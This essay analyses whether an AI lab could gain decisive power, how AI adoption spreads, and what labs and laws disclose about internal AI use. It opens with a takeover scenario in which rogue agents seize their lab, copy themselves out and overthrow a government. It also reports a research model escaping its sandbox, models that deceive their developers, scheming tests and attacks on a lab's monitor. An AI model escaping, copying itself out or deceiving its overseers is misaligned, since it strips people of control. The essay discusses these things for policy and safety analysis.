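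*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a scenario that begins inside a lab, where a rogue group of AI agents gains effective control of the company that built them and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of superhuman copies then take over infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government. All this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months, though Christiano stresses that the timing is highly uncertain.

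Patel reports Christiano's view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This could start without anyone outside the company adopting the AI. In this scenario, the lab loses control of its AI, and the AI gains power instead of the lab. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives this loss of control as a reason why racing for a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy for a country too.

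The weakest step in the story is the move from the internet to the government. Writing about similar stories two weeks before the interview, Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but objects that it would have to overcome all of them, and that the physical ones would take long enough for people to notice and react. Five independent steps, each with an even chance, would all succeed only about 3% of the time, but this calculation understates the odds of a takeover because the steps are not independent. An AI that can outwit a lab's security team is also more likely to outwit a general. The argument about time is stronger, at least for any plan that depends on new factories or robots.

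### Why inventing a technology first may not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the assumption that great intelligence brings great power. In *AI as Normal Technology* they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they think it depends on much more than intelligence. People today are biologically almost the same as people ten thousand years ago, yet they can alter the planet's climate, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, a highly intelligent model confined to a data centre has little power until somebody gives it money, equipment or authority.

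This usefully corrects stories in which a machine takes over the world by thinking alone, but it doesn't tell us how much access is enough. A lab already has money, computers, an internet connection and executives who can call government ministers. Hacking can also provide access that nobody meant to give.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known historical case that diffusion decides which countries become powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding compares two explanations. On the more familiar one, a country rises by inventing the most important new products and dominating the industries that make them. Ding thinks it rises by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools or computers, through its whole economy, and tests this on three periods:

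- In the first industrial revolution, Britain's rivals had excellent scientists, but Britain had far more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines across many trades.
- In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and other sciences. The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine-based manufacturing more widely, with the help of large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.
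- In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It did not, and the United States spread computing through its economy faster.

The common factor is a large supply of ordinary engineering skill, which a sufficiently capable AI might provide. A country with few mechanics in 1800 needed decades to train more, but a company in 2030 might rent a thousand competent AI engineers in an afternoon. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce, highly trained people and more on abundant compute and energy. For example, it estimates that AI could test a thousand new algorithms for factorising numbers in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

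If so, Ding's evidence would be a poor guide to how long AI will take to spread. Diffusion could still matter, because AI engineers need machines to work on and permission to change them. Steckler cites a theory by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the speed of military adoption depends on both money and the ability to reorganise. AI can supply labour, but generals may still be unwilling to disband regiments. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, similarly holds that military competition depends more on how broadly a force integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first.

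Ding's work is also hard to apply here because it explains why countries became richer and stronger over several decades, while the lab-first view concerns a sudden seizure of power. None of the three periods contains anything like that. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison in this respect, and they gave a few states great power without spreading through anyone's economy. Ding and Allan Dafoe have also studied military power directly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that they looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. That evidence is more relevant, but it comes from technologies, such as electricity, that could not design their own applications.

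### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

A country that wanted to dominate the world would have to deal with other countries' nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would give an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors might find submarines, swarms of tiny drones might disable missiles before launch, and better defences might shoot down the rest.

Such an attack has to work almost perfectly the first time. A single American ballistic-missile submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads, so an attacker that found all but one could still lose many of its cities. It could not rehearse against the real fleet without giving itself away. It would also need to build sensors, drones and interceptors in large numbers, which again depends on factories. During that time, a worried rival could hide its weapons better or put them on higher alert.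 An attacker might solve all these problems, but it would have to be very confident in plans it had tested only in simulations.

Nuclear weapons are a strong obstacle to world domination, but they are much less useful against a coup in one state. A government cannot threaten to bomb its own capital, and its rivals might not know that a coup had happened. Anyone who seized the United States government would also control its nuclear weapons.

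Rivals might act against the leader before it had a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain unilateral dominance through AI, others would sabotage the attempt. They could start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then attack power supplies or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres, which are large, fixed and easy to find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat alone could discourage any country from trying.

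For sabotage to work, rivals have to know when to act. A lab whose research has sped up looks much the same from outside, since it uses the same buildings and the same amount of electricity. The intelligence explosion Kokotajlo describes could be over within a year, and a government would have to decide before then whether reports of rapid progress justified an attack that might start a war. Sabotage is therefore a more serious obstacle to a slow or conspicuous race than to a short, secret one. It is also harder if the leader already uses AI to protect its networks.

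### How large a lead could be

Rivals can also steal a lab's advances. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate that fixing the labs' security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Christiano wants the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until then. He mainly fears that a lab might discover that its AI was dangerous and slow down, and that an adversary might then steal the model and race ahead.

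A stolen model still needs chips to run on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts American AI computing infrastructure at about ten times China's. A Chinese lab with a perfect copy of an American model would match its quality. But at that ratio, if both countries devoted the same share of their chips to the model, China could run only about a tenth as many copies.

The leading labs are already close together, even without theft. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. The United States has not been far ahead of China either, considering its greater resources. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that this had not produced a durable lead in capability. These comparisons rely mostly on public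 models, so a lab might be further ahead with something it hasn't released. The near-simultaneous discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that neither of those two labs had such a lead over the other.

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months, at or above the upper end of what Cotra describes. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a small lead may not be enough, because an AI able to overwhelm rivals who had only today's models might not overwhelm rivals who were slightly behind. Cotra answers that during an intelligence explosion, the same gap in calendar time can become a much larger gap in capability.

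The table shows roughly how far a leader is ahead of its nearest rival if its research has run at the higher speed for its whole lead. The gap is measured by how long the same progress would take at the ordinary pace.

| Lead in calendar time | Research at 2 times the ordinary pace | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months | About 4 years |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
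| 9 months | 18 months | 7.5 years | 37.5 years |

METR estimates a multiplier of about 2 for Anthropic, and at that speed a three-month lead is equivalent to half a year. *AI 2027* gives Agent-4 a multiplier of 50 for research on algorithms. If weapons research went as fast, a lead of five to seven months would match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War. But that assumption is very generous, because the coalition's lead consisted of aircraft, missiles and trained crews that it already had.

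Faster research also gives the leader no extra time to use its advantage. A rival three months behind would match the leader's current models in three months, unless the leader had stopped it by then. In that time a lab might cripple a competitor's computers or persuade a government to shut the competitor down, but it would be very unlikely to build an arms industry.

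## Whether more capable AI would remove the delays in adoption

Suppose a lab has built a superintelligence, controls it, and can sell it or use it however it likes. Unlike an arsenal, the better medicines and cheaper houses it might make possible don't have to arrive before a rival catches up. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, uses "imminent transformation" for the view that superintelligence would change the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. To do that, superintelligence would have to remove most of the delays that slowed earlier technologies.

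### What remains when thinking takes no time

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years and superintelligence makes 80% of it instant. Two years remain, so the programme is five times as fast. A still more intelligent AI would make no difference unless it could also shorten those two years.

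The law concerns shares of time, which can differ greatly from shares of tasks. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that when AI has automated 95% of a process, the other 5% can still limit its speed. If that 5% were waiting for approvals, and it took half the original time, the process could become at most twice as fast.

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Although Anthropic would benefit from promising quick results, it expects similar bottlenecks to set the pace of change that most people feel, even if AI development becomes fully automatic. More intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use, bring forward an election or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend.

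But Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, not how many can run at once. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because most don't depend on each other and many could have been made years earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Each resulting treatment might still spend years in trials, but many more could be tested at once if there were enough patients and doctors.

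Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human studies years or even decades.
- **Missing data.** Physicists have plenty of theories about particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
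- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back technologies that work, as they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for instance.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around all of them except the laws of physics. For example, it might invent a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals. He rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

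The next table sorts the delays by cause, because superintelligence would not affect them all equally.

| Cause of delay | Examples | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | Growing cells, watching patients for side effects, building factories | New methods and more equipment |
| Law and society | Licences, liability, trial rules, election dates, habits | Decisions by lawmakers, voters, managers and customers |
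| Faults in present AI | Invented legal cases, failure to learn on the job | Better AI |

A superintelligence would by definition lack most of the faults of present AI. Some legal and social delays would also shrink, because people check AI's work partly to catch its mistakes. But people would need time to find out that the new system was reliable, and courts and regulators might take much longer to act on that evidence. Many delays also have more than one cause. A clinical trial takes time because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients, but Amodei thinks that bureaucracy adds unnecessary time.

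### AI that learns a job like a new employee

Organisations often have to change how they work to use new software. The AI Futures Project describes how a hospital used to install a program that predicts sepsis. The medical director held long meetings, paid the developer millions of dollars, hired experts to connect the program to the hospital's systems and sent doctors on training courses. Using a chatbot requires almost none of this. A doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask if anything is missing, much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal.

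A superintelligence could read a company's files, ask colleagues questions and learn from its mistakes, so the company would not have to reorganise itself around the AI. Once one copy had learned the job, the company could run a thousand more without training each of them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, therefore expects the spread of such AI to look more like the arrival of skilled workers than like the spread of cars or trains.

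Present models fall well short of this. Patel has argued for a year and a half that they lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and he thinks it is totally wrong to suppose that GPT-6 could do all office work. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as John Deere, which makes farm machinery, use its models in their work. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in AI as Normal Technology that labs are reluctantly accepting that they have to do this hard work, instead of counting on superintelligence to remove the barriers. But the current need for engineers is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a lab would need them only until its models could do their job.

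Narayanan made a further objection in response to Anthropic's September 2026 figures on how much research Claude leads. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Narayanan expects the same in most office jobs. He thinks AI will take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people will do the essential work in between that is hard to specify.

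Human employees learn this in-between work by doing it, and an AI that learned as well as they do could presumably learn it too. Authority may be harder for an AI to obtain than skill. Before a bank let an AI approve large loans, it would have to decide who was responsible for any that went bad. Narayanan also wants people to keep some of this work because it lets them notice problems and stay in control. Some human bottlenecks could therefore remain because people choose to keep them.

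### Users who don't wait for permission

The AI Futures Project expects the boldest users, rather than cautious institutions, to set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Some patients consult ChatGPT instead of a doctor.

Bold users of AI may also hold high office. In April 2025 journalists reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs on different countries, because popular chatbots recommended much the same method. The administration denied it. If a staff member did ask a chatbot, a single session affected world trade, so the hours people spend using AI can be a poor guide to its influence.

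The 76% figure for doctors probably includes many uses besides second opinions on a diagnosis, since only a small minority in the American Medical Association's survey had used a chatbot for that. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from leaving decisions to AI. They think most doctors understand the difference between delegating a decision and asking for a check on their own work. Even an unreliable model can be good at spotting errors, so using AI as a check can spread quickly without changing who makes the decision.

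Bold users can determine how quickly AI is adopted wherever one person can act alone. A doctor can consult a chatbot in private, but can't replace a ward's night staff with AI unless the hospital, its insurers and its regulator agree. In other cases people can act alone but their gains cancel out, as when opposing lawyers both file longer documents. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition has similar effects in scientific research, where people can become more productive without much benefit to society.

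### New firms run by AI

Companies that use AI from the start might replace the ones that adopt it slowly. When industry was switching to electric motors, a new firm could plan its factory around them, and a firm staffed mainly by AI could have a similar advantage. Anthropic says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000 with today's models. If AI development becomes mostly automatic, Anthropic expects that a company of that size could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

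The next step would be a firm in which AI also makes most of the decisions. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain comes close to this, with the AI system Agent-4 controlling much of its daily operation, including its cybersecurity. Real models are far from this level. Binder compares watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

Technologik describes a scenario in which such firms trade mainly with each other. Someone asks an AI to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It pays a second AI to build a data centre, which pays a third to mine the metals, which pays a fourth for a power plant. Trillions of dollars could change hands before any person bought a finished product, so the firms would not have to wait for consumers to change their habits. But they would still need land, grid connections and permits, and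 would have to test whether the cure worked in people.

Getting around an existing industry can take a long time, as it did for Indian drug makers. In the 1990s they avoided the expensive research of Western companies by inventing much cheaper ways to make drugs. Technologik notes that they still needed years of trials, dealings with regulators and institutional change before they reshaped the industry. A superintelligence could find such an alternative faster, but putting it into practice would still require many of the same steps.

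New firms have the best chance in industries that anyone can enter, such as software. Even there, according to Narayanan, hopes and fears that customers would use AI to write their own programs and drop their suppliers have so far proved wrong. In medicine, a new firm would need the same licences as an old one. Some systems can't be replaced one firm at a time. For instance, an airline run by AI would still have to use the existing air traffic control system.

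Established firms might also catch up by using AI to learn what their best competitors know. In Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith gives the example of the mirror maker Zeiss, whose methods nobody can steal because they consist of many small tricks that its employees have never written down. Smith suggests that a lagging firm could use smart glasses, gloves and sensors to record everything its own workers do, then test improvements proposed by AI. This could spread know-how much faster, but the firm would still have to install the equipment, persuade its staff to wear it and run the tests.

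### Changing the rules and building factories

The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to tackle the remaining legal and physical delays. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes special economic zones, where a government gives AI land, perhaps in a desert, and lets it build factories without the usual regulations. AI would begin with existing car factories and human workers, then build robots, automated laboratories and other machines that speed up further construction.

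Alexander compares this to Willow Run, a factory that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and experience of building and staffing factories. Alexander thinks that a superintelligence would get similar help, because investors would want a share of the profits and the government would fear falling behind China. Buying factories would be easy, since by 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. *AI 2027* assumes that a superintelligence could do in one year what took wartime officials three, though Alexander admits he is sceptical about this.

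Willow Run is good evidence that factories can be built quickly when a government makes them a priority. But its only customer was a government at war that knew exactly what it wanted. An unregulated zone would remove fewer obstacles for products used outside it. A drug made there would still need approval wherever the patients lived. Amodei suggests that AI might help create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy for clinical trials, which would reduce the paperwork but not the time a disease takes to respond to treatment.

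Competition between governments might weaken rules that slow adoption. Binder argues that if one US state banned robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder also describes restraint as unstable. This argument is convincing for factories, which can move, but weaker for schools, hospitals and courts, which have to be near the people they serve and must follow local law.

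### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates industrial growth assuming AI that can do human work, but no superintelligence and no new technology. He starts from official tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. At present, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, because there would be nobody to work in many more factories if they were built. If robots could do all the work, the economy could make its own workers and put most of its output into further growth.

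A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its physical output about once a year, and that robots and chips costing ten times as much would barely slow this growth.

| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fully automated economy, with most output reinvested | About 1 year |
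| The same, allowing for construction time | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | About 4 years, then another 2 |

The last row matters most in the years just after superintelligence arrives. Today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them, so Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Investors would compete for machines and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first and might even draw more people into factory jobs.

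Robot production would have to grow a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Even at that rate, it would take four to five years to reach ten million a year. Annual output of industrial robot arms was about 570,000 and was doubling only every eight years. Epoch AI also studied sudden surges in demand, such as those during the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, and found that in the most comparable cases production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. It inferred that a similar surge could double the output of well-established types of robot every 10 to 16 months. Those estimates are for production run by ordinary engineers and managers, so a superintelligence might do better.

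Later growth could be much faster. In the Forethought conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill divide the "industrial explosion" into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines build more machines by themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss a case for output doubling every week. At that rate output would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks, so natural resources would soon limit growth.

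An industrial explosion would be a fast form of diffusion, because it would put AI to work in mines, power stations and factories across the economy. It would avoid one of the usual delays, the time existing organisations take to change their habits, by building new organisations. But the first phase would still require large numbers of people to take instructions from AI, and somebody would have to grant the land and the permits.

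Binder thinks slow adoption would at worst delay the explosion by a few years, which he calls a rounding error beside the uncertainty over whether AI able to do human work arrives in 2030 or 2050. Treating the delay as small is reasonable in a forecast of what will eventually happen. But the lab-first view concerns the period just after a lab succeeds, and a delay of a few years could last for all of it.

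Binder is also less worried than Jones and Tonetti about tasks that only people can do. If only one task in 20 still needed people, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that all of those workers could learn the task. If it required rare skills or a licence, the shortage would come much sooner.

The calculation covers growth in physical production, which Binder says does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. It therefore does not show how soon most people would get better care or legal advice. Giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output. Binder thinks that this would be possible within about a decade of full automation, but that whether it happened would depend on politics.

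### Whether an intelligence explosion matters

In November 2026, when much of the AI safety debate was about how soon recursive self-improvement might begin, Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) set out the arguments on both sides. The writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that an explosion is close, partly because each further advance in AI costs more. METR's study of Anthropic and Patel's comparison with mathematics support the opposite view. Smith writes that the longer he listens to these arguments, the less he thinks people should organise the safety debate around them.

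Earlier that year, Smith had given a reason to separate intelligence from its effects. He wrote in Noahpinion that superintelligence was "certainly here", because AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which human mathematicians had failed to resolve for 87 years. Yet most people still commuted, sat at a computer and collected a salary, and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than ten years before.

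He considers two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as poor governance. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence has diminishing returns, so that a much smarter machine might do many things only slightly better than a smart person. If Teslo is right, governments could get much more out of AI by removing the bottlenecks, but if Chollet is right, a smarter model would add little even after they did.

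Smith thinks AI could transform the economy in either case, because it has advantages besides intelligence. People can build more of it whenever they like, and it can process far more data than any person. It may also find patterns in nature that are too complicated for people to understand. These advantages depend on many data centres, robots and sensors throughout the economy. On this view, spreading the AI that already exists could raise living standards more than making one lab's model much smarter.

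This is a good argument about productivity, but it doesn't settle whether an explosion could shift power or cause a disaster before living standards changed. Smith's evidence also comes from models that, as Patel points out, still can't learn a job the way people do. The small changes in daily life by mid-2026 are therefore weak evidence of how quickly firms would use an AI that could learn that way.

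## What outsiders can learn about AI used inside labs

Surveys of workers and businesses can only measure the use of AI that is available to them. If a lab finished a model in January and didn't release it until December, every survey in between would cover only older models, however much the lab had done with the new one. Finding out whether an intelligence explosion has begun therefore requires information from inside the labs. Four measurements would help most: how long staff use a model before the public gets it, how much better it is than public models, how much of the lab's research is done by AI, and how much compute the lab devotes to it. Labs have published some information about each of these, but not on a fixed schedule.

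### Four measurements

The longer a lab uses a model before releasing it, the more out of date the public's picture can be, and each month of delay hides more progress when research is faster. Labs tend to mention this delay in passing, if at all. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying, without giving a date, that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. A starting date is also hard to define, because staff may try several unfinished versions of a model, each a little better than the last.

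A lab would measure the capability gap between its internal and public models by giving both the same tests. METR could include unreleased models in its study of Anthropic only because the company shared their scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their records of pretraining loss. All of this came out in November and December 2026, and outsiders can't count on an update. Test scores also miss part of the gap, because a lab may run a model in much larger set-ups than it offers the public. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

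Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in late 2026 on how much research AI does. Anthropic had its own models rate how much of the work Claude led, while OpenAI counted how many tasks of a given length its agents finished unaided. Because the measures differ, readers can compare each company with its own past but not with the other. Simple counts from a lab's records would be easier to check. A lab could report, for example, how long its models usually run before a person steps in, or what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. If that proportion fell quickly, outsiders would want to know whether people had come to trust the models or could no longer keep up.

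Outsiders know more about a lab's total compute than about how the lab divides it. Epoch AI estimates the power of the largest data centres, and Anthropic's accounts give its spending on research computing. But these figures don't show how much of the compute trained new models and how much ran AIs doing research. Charnock and colleagues would ask each lab what share of its internal model use goes to the models that do its most sensitive work, measured in computation or running time and averaged over a month. They think a shift of compute and staff towards internal use can show how quickly a lab is automating its research. This shift might also be visible before the research produces a better model.

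### Two proposals for disclosure

Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made one proposal in April 2025. Labs already publish "system cards", which describe a model's abilities, test results and safeguards, when they release a model. Under the proposal, they would write one before their own staff began to use the model, and show it to government agencies and selected employees. They would also:

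- test for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own, before internal use begins;
- decide who may use the model and for what;
- set up a board and a team to oversee its use;
- agree emergency plans with governments.

The proposal by Stix and colleagues draws on rules for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, which often restrict who can handle a substance inside the organisation that makes it. They suggest that a government could offer a lab energy or better security in exchange for information. They addressed the proposal to the companies, so it depends largely on the companies' consent.

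Charnock and colleagues thought that such proposals left open what a lab should disclose, so they listed four categories of information. They also changed the definition of an internally deployed model, because the one Stix and colleagues use would leave out a model like Mythos Preview once a few customers had access. The new definition covers any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that train other models.

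| Category | What a lab would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; their scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research; their share of the compute for internal use; any fields in which they are far ahead of public models |
| Usage | The kinds of task they do; whether they run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
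| Safety measures | Monitoring and controls; how the lab has tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for staff; which warning signs the lab looks for and how it would respond; how it updates its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

These items cover three of the four measurements fairly well. They leave out the delay, because none of them includes the date when staff began to use a model. A lab could add that date with almost no work, though competitors might learn from it how soon to expect the next release.

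Labs would have reasons to resist some of the other items. A company that learned a rival had moved much of its compute to internal research might do the same, so disclosure could speed up the race between labs. Charnock and colleagues would let labs publish rough summaries and give the details confidentially to regulators or trusted outside experts. Labs would report benchmark scores every 90 days, or sooner if they made a major update to an internal model. However, the best models already score near the maximum on some benchmarks, so their scores might stop rising even as the models kept improving.

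Outside experts can also find problems that a company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. But a lab might have to reveal something that alarms the public or a regulator, and Charnock and colleagues admit that they can't fully remove this deterrent. A lab in that position has the least reason to volunteer the information, which is a good argument for requiring disclosure by law.

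### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that mention internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds, according to PolicyRisk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed a revised version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

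| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company reports about internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it | The same | How it has used the model and expects to, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU regulators |
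| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the regulator | In its report on each model |
| Whether the public can read it | No, the summaries are exempt from public records law | No, for the same reason | The duty is to inform regulators, not the public |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's reporting schedule, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the EU requires reports to regulators, while California also requires public reports.

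California doesn't require a company to publish a report on a model that stays inside its lab. A company must publish one when it deploys a new model, and the law defines "deploy" as giving a third party access for purposes other than mainly developing or testing the model. Earlier in 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read as covering more than commercial release. California's lawmakers chose a narrow definition and dealt with internal use separately. A large developer must publish a general framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house. The public can therefore read a lab's procedures without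 knowing which models the lab is applying them to.

Even the confidential summaries may leave out the information most relevant to the lab-first view. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without human supervision, or escaping control. A lab that had made its research ten times faster, or secretly gained a large lead over its rivals, would have to mention this only if its assessment had treated it as part of such a risk. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which is the lab's partner in *AI 2027*. As Charnock and colleagues point out, neither California's law nor the EU code specifies what a company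 must disclose about its internal models.

The rules for accidents are stricter. Companies in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. This usually means that someone was harmed, but it can also mean that a model deceived its developer in a dangerous way. In New York, companies will have 72 hours, according to PolicyRisk. Both states ask whether the incident was connected with internal use. From 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the incidents without naming the companies, so the public may learn how often internal models cause serious trouble.

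California also protects employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, but the new protection covers only those whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher in another role who noticed that AI had taken over most of the lab's work would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company like Anthropic. The law's effect probably depends more on companies' fear of bad publicity and on how well officials understand the summaries they receive.

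### Reviews and assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has gone further than these laws in one respect, because it now requires a model to pass a safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company had tightened its rules after a research model broke out of its isolated test environment in July and got into another company's systems.

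During research at OpenAI, people use a model only in isolated environments. Once the model passes a review, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before allowing this access, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easy its behaviour is to monitor. It also replays records of past programming work to see what the model tends to do. Once access is granted, the company monitors everything the model does for staff.

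There is good reason to keep watching a model after the review, because new kinds of failure can appear once people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described such failures when a few employees used a model built for long tasks. The company's existing tests had missed them, so it suspended access and wrote new tests.

The review gives OpenAI a clear start date for measuring the delay before release, though the company is not obliged to publish it. The review also comes too late to catch some important uses, because OpenAI uses models for serious work while they are still in the research stage, as it did with the 10,000 agents. In principle, a model could speed up the company's AI research without ever going into general staff use. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board check the decisions, so outsiders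 still have to trust the company's account.

Some outsiders are now getting a closer look. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced two days earlier, names four organisations that will work on site: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who think the terms fall far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before they discuss anything of substance.

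OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The limits matter because test results leave out much of what outsiders want to know. For example, employees know whether they still choose the experiments themselves, and a casual remark from one could reveal more about this than a benchmark. Still, having on-site assessors who can examine internal models and training is much better than waiting for a system card.

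### A shared worry and Reed's objection

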